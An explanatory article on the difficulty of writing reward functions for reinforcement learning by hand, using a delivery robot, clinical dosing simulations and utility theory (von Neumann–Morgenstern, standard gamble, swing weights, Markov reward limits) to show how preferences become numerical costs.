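# Writing reward functions by hand in reinforcement learning: how preferences become numerical costs, and why this is difficult

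## What is a reward function, and why does someone have to write it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the behaviour that earns the largest total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. In the standard setting a person writes this rule by hand, often in a few lines of code, and has to express in it everything they want from the agent.

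Introductory texts mostly take the reward function as given. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found that the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, has only four paragraphs on how to design a reward function when no performance measure exists beforehand.

### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a series of choices whose results are partly a matter of chance. An MDP consists of:

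- a set of states $S$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $r(s, a)$, which assigns a number to each state-action pair, meaning a state together with one action available in it;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

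A full specification also gives the probability of starting in each state. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state description must include anything from the past that still matters. Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well and write $r(s, a, s')$.

For example, a delivery robot in an office building has to carry a parcel from the loading bay to a desk on the far side. It can take a short route through a crowded corridor or a longer route through an empty one. The state consists of the robot's position, whether it still has the parcel, and whether a person is in its way. The robot's actions are choosing a route at the loading bay and moving forward or waiting in a corridor. The transition probabilities describe how often someone steps in front of the robot and how often it bumps into them if it then moves forward.

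The costs of a trip could include time and battery charge. The robot may also hit someone or make people press themselves against the wall to let it by, and the parcel may arrive late or not at all. Which route is better depends on how much each of these matters relative to the others, and the description of the building doesn't determine that.

### Return, policy and value

When the agent acts, it produces a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. The return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards scaled down:

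$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward only ten steps away keeps about 0.1%. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent is concerned only with the next reward when $\gamma = 0$ and becomes more far-sighted as $\gamma$ approaches 1. He also notes that going for the largest immediate reward can cut off access to later ones and so lower the return. He justifies discounting as the mathematically simplest way to handle an interaction with no fixed end.

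A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state (or gives each action a probability). Reinforcement learning looks for an optimal policy, one with the highest expected return:

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,G(\tau) \mid \pi\,\right]$$

The goal is to find a way for the robot to behave that yields the largest sum of discounted rewards on average.

The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards when the agent follows a particular policy:

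$$V^{\pi}(s) = r(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

The value of a state is the reward for the next action plus the discounted average value of the states that action can lead to. $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. Reward and value can differ a great deal. When the robot drives the first metre of the long corridor, it uses time and battery and delivers nothing, so the reward is slightly negative, but the value may be high because the robot usually delivers a parcel at the other end.

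A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. A cost of 5 is a reward of −5, and the policy that maximises expected return also minimises expected total cost. The choice of term depends mostly on the field. According to a comparison by Knox and colleagues, researchers in motion planning and control theory use costs, those in utility theory use the utility of a whole trajectory, and those in evolutionary algorithms use fitness, which is similar but not identical to return. Writing a cost function is therefore difficult for the same reasons as writing a reward function.

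### Why the reward is unlike the rest of the model

An engineer can measure transition probabilities. If the robot goes down the crowded corridor two hundred times, the fraction of runs in which somebody blocked its path is an estimate that improves with more runs. No such procedure exists for the reward. A camera can detect that a person stepped aside for the robot, but not how many minutes of delay would be as bad, because that depends on what somebody wants.

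Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call the observability of reward a "convenient fiction" of the reinforcement learning literature, one that holds only in very specific settings where the performance criteria are simple, objective and observable. They also note that a system's dynamics are often fairly stable, while the reward function varies with the user. One careful study of the corridor could therefore serve every owner of such a robot, but no single reward function could, because a hospital and a parcel depot with identical floor plans might reasonably want different routes.

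*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) writes an MDP without its reward function as $\mathcal{M} \setminus r$. It assumes that a true reward function exists and that nobody can observe it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) also removes the discount factor, $\gamma$, since in practice the designer picks that too. The discount factor determines how much future outcomes count, so a robot with a low $\gamma$ gives very little weight to a collision a minute ahead.

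The same robot, in the same building and with the same algorithm, can learn to take either route depending on a few numbers that a person typed into the reward function. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on using language models to design rewards, describes the reward as the only task-specific signal in the agent's objective and concludes that it "entirely determines" the behaviour the agent learns. That is somewhat too strong, because the learning algorithm and the discount factor also affect the outcome.

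### Games, roads and clinics

The need to write a reward function is easy to overlook in games, because their rules come with a score. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes some of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning in games. For the board game Go, the reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. But it is not always clear or agreed when a game of Go is over and who has won, so the developers had to adopt a scoring rule that gives a computable result for any game. Sony's racing agent for the video game Gran Turismo had to beat human champions and also respect the sport's rules of good conduct. Those rules are important but loosely defined, and the designers had to express them as numbers.

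Mathewson concludes that people supplied the reward in every reinforcement learning environment he knows of. This includes games, where someone had specified the reward earlier, when they designed the game or coded the simulator.

Driving has no such score. Knox and colleagues list what a reward function for a self-driving car might have to cover: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers, road maintenance and the climate. A designer has to find a way to measure each of these and combine the measurements into one number. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and local residents all have a stake in that number, and they don't all want the same thing. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the driving literature, adds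 that driving depends on the region, the weather and the kind of road, so a reward function that suits one setting may not suit another.

The same problem arises in medicine and public health. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' test problems include insulin dosing for people with diabetes and lockdown rules in a pandemic. A glucose monitor measures blood sugar, but it can't measure how many hours of high blood sugar are as bad as one dangerous low. Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases each lockdown policy would produce, but the designer still has to judge whether fewer critical cases under a long, strict lockdown are better or worse than more cases under looser rules, and by how much.

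### Task metric and proxy reward

So far "the reward" has meant a statement of what the designer wants, but in practice there are often two separate functions. The task metric measures the success the designer cares about. Booth and colleagues write it as $M(\tau)$, a number for a whole trajectory. The agent trains on the reward function, which is a proxy for the metric when the two differ.

One reason to use a proxy is that the thing people care about can't be measured directly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives the example of passenger discomfort, which a designer must replace with something measurable, such as a satisfaction score. For the delivery robot, a designer might replace "don't bother people" with the number of times the robot comes within half a metre of someone.

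The other reason is speed of learning. A sparse reward is zero except at success or failure. The robot gets a reward when the parcel reaches the desk and nothing before. Such a reward often matches the task metric exactly, but an untrained robot that wanders at random may make thousands of attempts without reaching the desk, and until it does, every attempt scores the same. A dense reward is nonzero at most steps, for instance giving the robot a little for each metre it moves closer to the desk. Adding terms like this to guide learning is called reward shaping.

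The choice of reward function can greatly affect how quickly an agent trains. OpenAI trained its main agent for the video game Dota 2 on a weighted sum of many in-game signals, with weights chosen by people who knew the game well. In a side experiment, OpenAI rewarded an agent only for winning and penalised it only for losing. Mathewson recounts that this agent trained about ten times more slowly.

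Booth and colleagues study a much smaller task that shows the metric and the two kinds of reward side by side. An agent moves on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it may become thirsty with probability 0.1. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The matching sparse reward is 1 on each such step and 0 on all other steps.

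An earlier search by Singh, Lewis and Barto, on a version of the task without a time limit, found that a dense reward performed best:

| State of the agent | Sparse reward (same as the metric) | Best dense reward in the earlier search |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The small increase from −0.05 to −0.01 signals that drinking helps, even before the agent has ever found the food. The last two rows score the same on the metric, but strangely, the dense reward is twice as high when the agent is thirsty. I doubt anyone would come up with that from reading the task description.

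This is why some authors define reward design as a search. *MLREF* gives the formula, which goes back to work from 2010:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; F(\pi_{r})$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the policy that a given learning algorithm produces from training on $r$, and $F$ is a separate function that measures how well that policy does the task. On this definition, the best reward is the one that leads to the best behaviour, whether or not it resembles the task metric.

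A proxy that is easy to learn from may favour the wrong behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between two extremes: rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with what the designer intends, and rewards that are well aligned but too sparse to learn from. Finding a workable point in between takes trial and error, which the paper calls laborious and error-prone even for experts.

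In the grid task, a designer can check the result with a metric that counts the steps. For driving, that check is mostly missing. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether a driving objective conforms to the interests of the people it affects, and found none. The designer of a self-driving car therefore has to write both the proxy and the metric for judging it, or go without the metric.

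### Three difficulties

Regan and Boutilier, who propose asking users only for the reward information that matters to the choice of policy, give three reasons why specifying a reward is hard. First, the user has to turn judgements of "good" and "bad" into precise numbers, and decision analysts have long recognised that people find it extremely difficult to say exactly how strong their preferences are. Second, the user has to do this for every state and action. One of their toy problems, with two computer servers sharing three units of resource, already has 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action pairs. Building the reward from a few measured attributes eases this burden somewhat. Third, people may confuse immediate reward with long-term value, since a state can seem good merely because it makes other good states reachable. A building manager who is asked how good it is for the robot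 to be at the entrance of the empty corridor may well answer "good", because a safe delivery usually follows. That answer is an estimate of $V(s)$, and if the manager enters it as $r(s, a)$, the return counts the benefit of the delivery twice.

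## How is a preference turned into a numerical cost?

The owner of the delivery robot can probably rank the ways a trip might end. A prompt delivery without a collision is best, a late delivery without a collision is worse, and a trip on which the robot bumps into someone is worst. This ranking is an ordinal preference, which gives only the order of the outcomes. A cardinal preference also includes how much better or worse each outcome is than the others, so it makes sense to call a bump fifty times as bad as a delay.

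People can often rank outcomes without being able to say how much better one is than another. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, give the example of chess commentators, who mark positions with symbols ranging from a decisive advantage for White, through equal chances, to a decisive advantage for Black. Any player can tell from the symbols which of two positions is better for White, but not what percentage of games White would win from each. In robot football, a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but it is hard to say by how much.

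### Why a ranking is not enough

If every action had a certain result, the ranking would do. The robot would pick the action that leads to the highest-ranked outcome. But suppose the short corridor usually gives a prompt delivery and ends in a bump on 1.5% of trips, while the long corridor always gives a delivery three minutes late. The short corridor leads sometimes to the best outcome and sometimes to the worst, and the long one always leads to the outcome in the middle. Two sets of numbers with the same ranking can favour different routes:

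| Outcome | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no bump | 0 | 0 |
| Three minutes late, no bump | −3 | −3 |
| Prompt, with a bump | −4 | −400 |

With the first set, the short corridor has an expected score of 0.015 × (−4) = −0.06, which is higher than the long corridor's −3. With the second set, the short corridor's expected score is −6, so the long corridor scores higher. We can't tell from the owner's ranking which set is right.

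In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) divide preference elicitation into two problems, finding out which events a person prefers to others and finding out by how much. For the second problem, they rely on the expected utility hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if each event is given a number, with higher numbers for preferred events, the person will choose the gamble with the highest average number.

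### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved when such numbers exist. Their theorem concerns lotteries. A lottery, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, assigns probabilities to consequences, for example $100 with probability 0.5, $300 with probability 0.3 and $200 otherwise. Each of the robot's routes is a lottery over trips. The theorem has four axioms:

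- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a given chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

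Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four has a utility function $u$, which gives a number to each outcome. If lottery $L$ gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, and lottery $M$ gives it with probability $q_i$, then

$$L \text{ is at least as good as } M \iff \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i) \ge \sum_i q_i\, u(x_i)$$

Continuity is the axiom an owner is most likely to resist. It requires that the owner accept some chance of a bump, however tiny, to save a few minutes, and many people would object that no saving of time is worth hitting a person. But a robot that moves among people always has some chance of hitting one, so an owner who accepted no chance would have to leave it switched off. An infinite penalty for bumps doesn't help, because every policy with a nonzero chance of a bump would score minus infinity, whether it was careful or reckless.

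The theorem leaves two things about the numbers free. If $u$ represents someone's preferences, so does

$$v(x) = a\,u(x) + b, \qquad a > 0$$

The constant $b$ moves the zero point and $a$ changes the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The ratios between differences in score stay the same. Suppose an on-time trip scores 0, a trip four minutes late scores −4, and a trip with a bump scores −200. The bump lowers the score fifty times as much as the delay does, and this remains true after any such conversion.

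A penalty of 200 per bump therefore has meaning only relative to the penalty per minute. Penalties of 1 per minute and 200 per bump lead to the same policy as penalties of 0.005 per minute and 1 per bump. The zero point needs more care in a reward function, because the theorem is about whole outcomes while the agent collects rewards step by step. Adding 100 to the score of every trip doesn't change which policy is best, but adding 2 to the reward for every minute raises the scores of long trips more than those of short ones. It also turns a penalty of 1 per minute into a gain of 1, so the robot would do best to stay in the corridor and never deliver the parcel.

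Splitting the utility of a whole trip into rewards for its steps is also a further assumption, which some preferences don't satisfy.

### The standard gamble

The theorem guarantees that the numbers exist but doesn't supply them. Decision analysts find them with the standard gamble, which uses a person's choices between a sure thing and a lottery. For the robot it goes like this:

1. The analyst picks the best and the worst outcome and fixes their utilities. A prompt trip without a bump gets 1, and a prompt trip with a bump gets 0.
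2. The analyst picks an outcome in between, such as a delivery four minutes late without a bump.
3. The owner chooses between this delay for certain and a gamble that ends in a bump with probability $p$ and in a prompt, safe delivery otherwise.
4. The analyst changes $p$ until the owner no longer cares which one they get. Say the owner takes the gamble at 1%, refuses it at 5%, and is indifferent at 2%.
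5. The delay must then have the same utility as the gamble, which is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98.

On this scale a four-minute delay costs 0.02 and a bump costs 1. If each minute matters as much as the next, one minute costs 0.005. Changing the unit so that a minute costs 1 makes the bump cost 200. The same result comes directly from setting the four minutes equal to the expected cost of the bump:

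$$4 = 0.02 \times c_{\text{bump}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c_{\text{bump}} = \frac{4}{0.02} = 200$$

The owner never has to say "200", and probably wouldn't have known how to arrive at it. Regan and Boutilier make their own questions easier in the same way. They ask whether the reward for a state-action pair is at least $b$, which seems to require a direct valuation, but they note that an analyst can recast the question as a standard gamble. For the owner, "Is a bump no worse than 250 extra minutes?" becomes "Would you accept a 1.6% chance of a bump to save four minutes?", since 4/0.016 = 250. The owner only has to answer yes or no, and either answer narrows the range.

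The probability is in the denominator, so small differences in the owner's answer have large effects on the cost. An owner who accepts a 4% chance of a bump puts its cost at 100, while one who accepts a 1% chance puts it at 400.

### Trade-offs and swing weights

When an outcome involves little or no uncertainty, the analyst can ask the owner directly how many minutes avoiding it is worth. If the owner would let the robot wait half a minute to spare someone from squeezing against the wall, each squeeze has a cost of 0.5. If the owner would accept one extra minute to save five percentage points of battery charge, each point has a cost of 0.2. The unit here is minutes, but money would also work, and a hospital might prefer nurses' working time.

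Pairwise questions become tedious when there are many measures. Multi-attribute utility theory is the part of decision analysis that deals with outcomes that differ in several respects, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote the classic text on it. In swing weighting, one of its methods, the analyst lists the worst and best realistic levels of each measure. The analyst then asks the owner to imagine a robot that is at the worst level on every measure and to choose which measure they would move from worst to best first. That swing gets 100 points, and the owner rates the other swings against it.

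| Measure | Worst | Best | Points for the swing | Points per unit | Cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery time | 14 min | 4 min | 100 | 10 per minute | 1 |
| Chance of a bump | 2% | 0% | 40 | 2,000 per bump | 200 |
| Battery charge used | 10% | 5% | 10 | 2 per percentage point | 0.2 |

Dividing the points by the size of the swing gives the points per unit, and dividing that by the 10 points for a minute gives the cost in minutes. This owner's answers are consistent with the earlier ones, so the cost of a bump is again 200 minutes.

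The cost of a bump depends as much on the ranges as on the points. If the worst robot had a 4% chance of a bump and the owner still gave that swing 40 points, a bump would cost 1,000 points, or 100 minutes. A designer therefore learns little by asking someone how important safety is compared with speed. The answer "Safety matters less than half as much as speed" fits the table above, but with other ranges it also fits a bump cost of 20 or 2,000 points.

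Some reward functions in medicine have exactly this form. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* uses one for dosing givinostat, a drug for the blood disease polycythemia vera. The reward is the sum of three terms, one each for platelets, white blood cells and haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells). Each term combines three scores between 0 and 1, with weights of 10, 7 and 5. The largest weight applies to the level of the blood measure at the end of a treatment cycle. Because the scores all have the same range, the weights are swing weights, and raising the first score from 0 to 1 adds twice as much reward as raising the last from 0 to 1. The maximum reward for a cycle is 3 × (10 + 7 + 5) = 66.

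The designers set these weights themselves. They also gave a cycle with severe toxicity a reward of 0, the same as a cycle without severe toxicity in which all nine scores are 0. A doctor might disagree that the two are equally bad, but it's hard to notice from the weights alone that the reward treats them that way.

### How precise does the number have to be?

Take a short corridor that saves three minutes and has a 1.5% risk of a bump. The owner's three possible answers give these results:

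| Accepted risk for saving 4 minutes | Cost of a bump | Expected bump cost in the corridor | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100 | 1.5 | Short |
| 2% | 200 | 3 | Tie |
| 1% | 400 | 6 | Long |

The best route changes at a bump cost of 200. For any corridor that saves $m$ minutes at a risk $p$, the boundary is $m/p$, and the designer only needs to know whether the owner's bump cost is above or below it. Suppose the building has two more shortcuts, one that saves five minutes at a 1% risk (boundary 500) and one that saves one minute at a 2% risk (boundary 50). If the owner can say only that a bump costs between 100 and 400, the designer already knows that the robot should take the five-minute shortcut and avoid the one-minute shortcut. More questions would help only with the corridor whose boundary is 200.

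Even near the boundary, a small error does little harm. If the true cost is 210 and the designer writes 190, the robot takes the wrong corridor on every trip, but the loss is only 0.015 × 210 − 3 = 0.15 minutes per trip. If the true cost is 400 and the designer writes 100, the robot makes the same mistake but loses three minutes per trip, as much as the shortcut saves. Precision therefore matters only near a boundary, and only large errors that cross it do serious harm.

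Regan and Boutilier build on the same fact. They cite research that found imprecise utilities were often enough to make an optimal or nearly optimal one-off decision, and they find that this often holds for sequences of decisions too. In an MDP the environment can help, because bounds on the rewards, combined with the transition probabilities, can show that some regions of the state space are worse than others whatever the exact rewards are.

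This argument is weaker for a self-driving car than for a robot that faces a handful of corridors in one building. The car faces a huge variety of situations, each with its own time saving and risk, so the boundaries may be spread over the whole range of plausible costs. The designer can't expect all of them to lie far from the chosen number.

### When the answers disagree

Suppose the same owner is asked directly for the longest delay they would accept to avoid one certain bump, and answers 30 minutes. This implies a bump cost of 30, whereas their answer about the gamble implied 200. At a cost of 30, the short corridor is clearly better, because it saves 3 minutes and adds an expected bump cost of only 0.015 × 30 = 0.45 minutes. At 200, the routes tie. If the owner satisfied the axioms and every minute counted the same, both answers would have implied the same cost. So either the owner is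 inconsistent or the minutes don't all count the same. The second is quite possible, since a parcel that arrives half an hour late may be useless, which would make the thirtieth minute of delay much worse than the first.

Health economists have to deal with the same problem when they put numbers on states of health. In their version of the standard gamble, a person with a chronic illness chooses between living with it and a treatment that may cure or kill. In the time trade-off, the person chooses between a longer life with the illness and a shorter life in good health. The two can give different numbers even for someone who is perfectly consistent. Imagine a person for whom the utility of $T$ healthy years is $\sqrt{T}$, so that later years add less than earlier ones, and the utility of $T$ years of illness is $h\sqrt{T}$, with death at 0. This person is indifferent between ten years with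 the illness and seven healthy years. The usual time trade-off calculation divides the years and gives the illness a value of 7/10 = 0.70. But the indifference means that

$$h\sqrt{10} = \sqrt{7} \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \approx 0.84$$

In the standard gamble, the same person would accept up to a 16% risk of death for a cure, which gives a utility of 0.84. Both answers are valid. They differ because the time trade-off formula assumes that all years count equally, but this person values some years more than others.

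Researchers disagree about whether utilities measured from choices between gambles also apply to choices without risk. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility with the older idea of utility in riskless situations, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Peter Wakker replied that game theorists already use the same numbers as a unit of exchange between players, and that this is as disputable as any other use of them under certainty. The dispute matters for reward functions because they combine risky and riskless outcomes. The robot's return adds up the minutes it takes, which are nearly certain, and its bumps, which depend on chance.

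People may also break the axioms. Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that expected utility theory has faced empirical and conceptual criticism. According to Quiggin, its most prominent critic was the French economist Maurice Allais, whose best-known examples challenge the independence axiom. In a similar example for the robot, an owner prefers a certain delay of four minutes to a 3% chance of a bump. If half of all trips get cancelled whichever option the owner picks, the choice becomes one between a 50% chance of the delay and a 1.5% chance of a bump. By independence, the owner should still prefer the delay, but an owner who likes certainty for its own sake may switch, because neither option is certain any more. If each minute of delay costs 1, the first choice implies that a bump costs more than 4/0.03, or about 133. The second implies that it costs less than 2/0.015,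 which is the same number, so no single cost for a bump fits both choices.

Small probabilities are also hard to judge consistently. An owner who thinks of any risk under 5% as "small" might answer 1%, 2% or 4% on different days, and those answers gave costs of 400, 200 and 100. The wording may matter too. At twenty trips a day, a 2% risk per trip averages two bumps in a five-day week. In theory the owner should give the same answer to both descriptions, since they describe the same lottery, but an owner who accepts "2%" may well refuse "two people a week".

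A designer can ask the question in more than one way and keep the lowest and highest costs as a range. If the best route is the same for every cost in that range, the disagreement between answers doesn't matter. If it isn't, the owner has to choose which answer to use rather than average them, which would hide the disagreement.

### A penalty for death

Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009) faced a harder version of this problem in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*. They proposed using reinforcement learning to discover cancer treatments that adapt to each patient and account for delayed effects, and tested the idea in a simulation. The 2019 survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* credits them with the first use of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state, to choose chemotherapy doses.

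Fürnkranz and colleagues later reused the simulation. A patient has a tumour of size $Y$ and a toxicity level $X$, which measures how badly the drug affects their wellness. Each month for six months the agent picks a dose $D$ between 0 and 1. The two quantities then change by

$$\Delta Y = 0.15\max(X, X_0) - 1.2\,(D - 0.5), \qquad \Delta X = 0.1\max(Y, Y_0) + 1.2\,(D - 0.5)$$

where $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are the starting values. Once the tumour reaches zero it doesn't return. A higher dose shrinks the tumour and raises toxicity by the same amount, so going from 0.4 to 0.7 takes an extra 0.36 off the tumour that month and adds 0.36 to toxicity. Both raise the danger of death, through a monthly hazard rate of $\exp(-4 + X + Y)$. With $X$ and $Y$ both held at 0.5, the chance of dying within a month is about 5%. At 1 it is about 13%, and at 2 it is about 63%.

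For the agent to learn from this, somebody had to put tumour size, toxicity and death on one scale. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, this took four threshold values and eight utility scores. Zhao and colleagues noticed that these numbers strongly influenced the results. The penalty for a patient's death was −60, which Fürnkranz and colleagues call "a rather arbitrary number". They argue that in medicine such a reward function is extremely hard to specify and will always be open to debate.

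How severe a penalty of −60 is depends on the other scores, because the unit is arbitrary. If a treatment brings a benefit scored at 6, the agent will accept up to 10 percentage points of extra risk of death to get it, since 0.10 × 60 = 6. In *Preparing for the next pandemic*, which describes simulated treatment of runaway inflammation, the penalty for death is about 1,000. Each unit of bodily damage removed adds 1 to the score and each unit of intervention subtracts 1, so death counts about as much as 1,000 units of either. The larger penalty doesn't by itself make the paper's designers more protective of their patients than Zhao and colleagues.

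The thresholds are judgements too. *Kernel-Based Distributed Q-Learning* (2023) uses a similar simulated trial with its own scores. Eliminating the tumour scores 1.5, and shrinking it by at least 0.5 in a month scores 0.5. Shrinking it by 0.49 without eliminating it scores nothing. A designer who uses thresholds has to put them somewhere, even though few doctors would consider a difference of 0.01 decisive.

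Fürnkranz and colleagues used preferences between courses of treatment instead of numerical rewards. They preferred a treatment that the patient survived to one that the patient didn't. If the patient died under both, the two were incomparable. If the patient survived both, one was better only if its highest toxicity and final tumour size were both no worse than the other's. They simulated 1,000 patients for training, with four possible doses. For each pair of doses in a given state, they ran ten pairs of simulated treatments and recorded a preference when one dose won significantly more of the comparisons. On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate than any of the four fixed doses or a random choice of dose. They didn't compare it with a policy trained on the −60 reward, so we can't tell from this result whether that reward would have led to a worse policy.

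A good reply to their objection is that any policy has to pick a dose, and that choice trades tumour size against toxicity and the risk of death, whether or not anybody has written down the exchange rate. An observer can often estimate this rate. If the delivery robot always takes the corridor that saves three minutes at a 1.5% risk, it behaves as if a bump costs at most 200. If it also refuses the shortcut that saves one minute at a 2% risk, it behaves as if a bump costs at least 50. Published reward functions for driving imply crash trade-offs in the same way. An inconsistent policy implies different rates in different places, so it makes several trade-offs instead of one.

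The method of comparisons also contains such trade-offs. Fürnkranz and colleagues count which dose wins more often, and a win because the patient lived counts the same as a win because the patient had a smaller tumour and less toxicity. A dose that often wins on tumour size and toxicity can therefore make up for occasionally losing on survival. The researchers are right that −60 is arbitrary and that experts find it easier to compare two courses of treatment than to invent a score. But a doctor who disagrees with −60 can at least see the number and ask for a different one.

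## Which preferences can no reward function express?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives a number to each whole trip of the delivery robot. A reward function has to produce that number by adding up smaller ones, one for each step of the trip. Reinforcement learning usually takes for granted that this is possible. The standard statement of the assumption is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, according to which we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. For a trajectory $\tau$ with utility $u(\tau)$, it requires that

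$$u(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Each term depends only on the current state and action, so the reward is called a Markov reward. Utility theory requires only that $u(\tau)$ exists, and $u(\tau)$ splits into such a sum for some preferences but not others.

### When a utility splits into steps

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly which preferences the hypothesis covers. They start from preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some step-by-step reward always exists. The designer can simply pay the agent the change in utility that each new step $t$ brings after the history $h$:

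$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These changes add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward for each step depends on everything that came before it, so a program with limited memory may be unable to compute that reward.

For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let $A$ and $B$ be two ways in which things could continue, and let $t$ be a step that comes before either of them. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that

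$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$$

Adding a step at the start may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse the difference or create one where there was none. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward represents it. The discount factor in their theorem may vary from step to step, and the usual fixed $\gamma$ is a special case.

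A deadline breaks the fifth axiom. Suppose a parcel is useless after ten minutes and the owner cares about nothing else, so a nine-minute trip and a ten-minute trip are equally good. If the robot first has to wait a minute for a lift, the parcel arrives after ten minutes on the shorter trip and eleven on the longer one, which is too late. Adding the same wait to both trips has made one better than the other. Including the time since the order in the state removes this problem.

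The first four axioms also exclude some goals. Completeness rules out preferences that leave two things incomparable, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible example. Another would be the preferences of Fürnkranz and colleagues, who left two cancer treatments incomparable when the patient died under both.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked a similar question about preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy. He adds three axioms to the four of expected utility theory. The agent must be indifferent between policies that differ only in situations that never arise. Its plans before an action must agree with its preferences just after it. Following a policy for a very long time must be worth nearly as much as following it forever. From these he derives

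$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\; \mathbb{E}\big[U(s', \Pi)\big]$$

where $a\Pi$ means taking action $a$ and then following policy $\Pi$. The discount $\Gamma$ can depend on the state and action, and can even exceed 1 at some steps, provided that there is discounting in the long run.

Pitis shows why a fixed discount is too restrictive with an example in which someone walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, and can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and routes that include a jump have separate utilities. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward function that values the best routes correctly gives the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses the order of those two paths. Pitis shows that the problem arises for every fixed $\gamma$ below 1.

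More encouragingly, he also proves that for any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, some reward function makes the truly best policy optimal and gives it the correct value. Only the ranking of worse policies may be wrong. These errors still matter, because an agent that never finds the best policy has to choose among the others.

### Two choices that have to match

Suppose the robot carries a bookcase in two halves, one per trip, and can take each half to the left room or the right room. The owner wants both halves in the same room but doesn't mind which. The robot makes its first choice in state $x$ and its second in state $y$, which is the same whatever the first choice was. The owner gives left–left and right–right a utility of 1, and left–right and right–left a utility of 0. These are valid utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

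A Markov reward gives the two trips a return of $r(x, \text{first}) + \gamma\, r(y, \text{second})$. For left–left to beat left–right,

$$r(x, L) + \gamma\, r(y, L) > r(x, L) + \gamma\, r(y, R) \;\Rightarrow\; r(y, L) > r(y, R)$$

For right–right to beat right–left,

$$r(x, R) + \gamma\, r(y, R) > r(x, R) + \gamma\, r(y, L) \;\Rightarrow\; r(y, R) > r(y, L)$$

Both can't be true, so no Markov reward expresses the preference. Changing $\gamma$ or the rewards in $x$ makes no difference.

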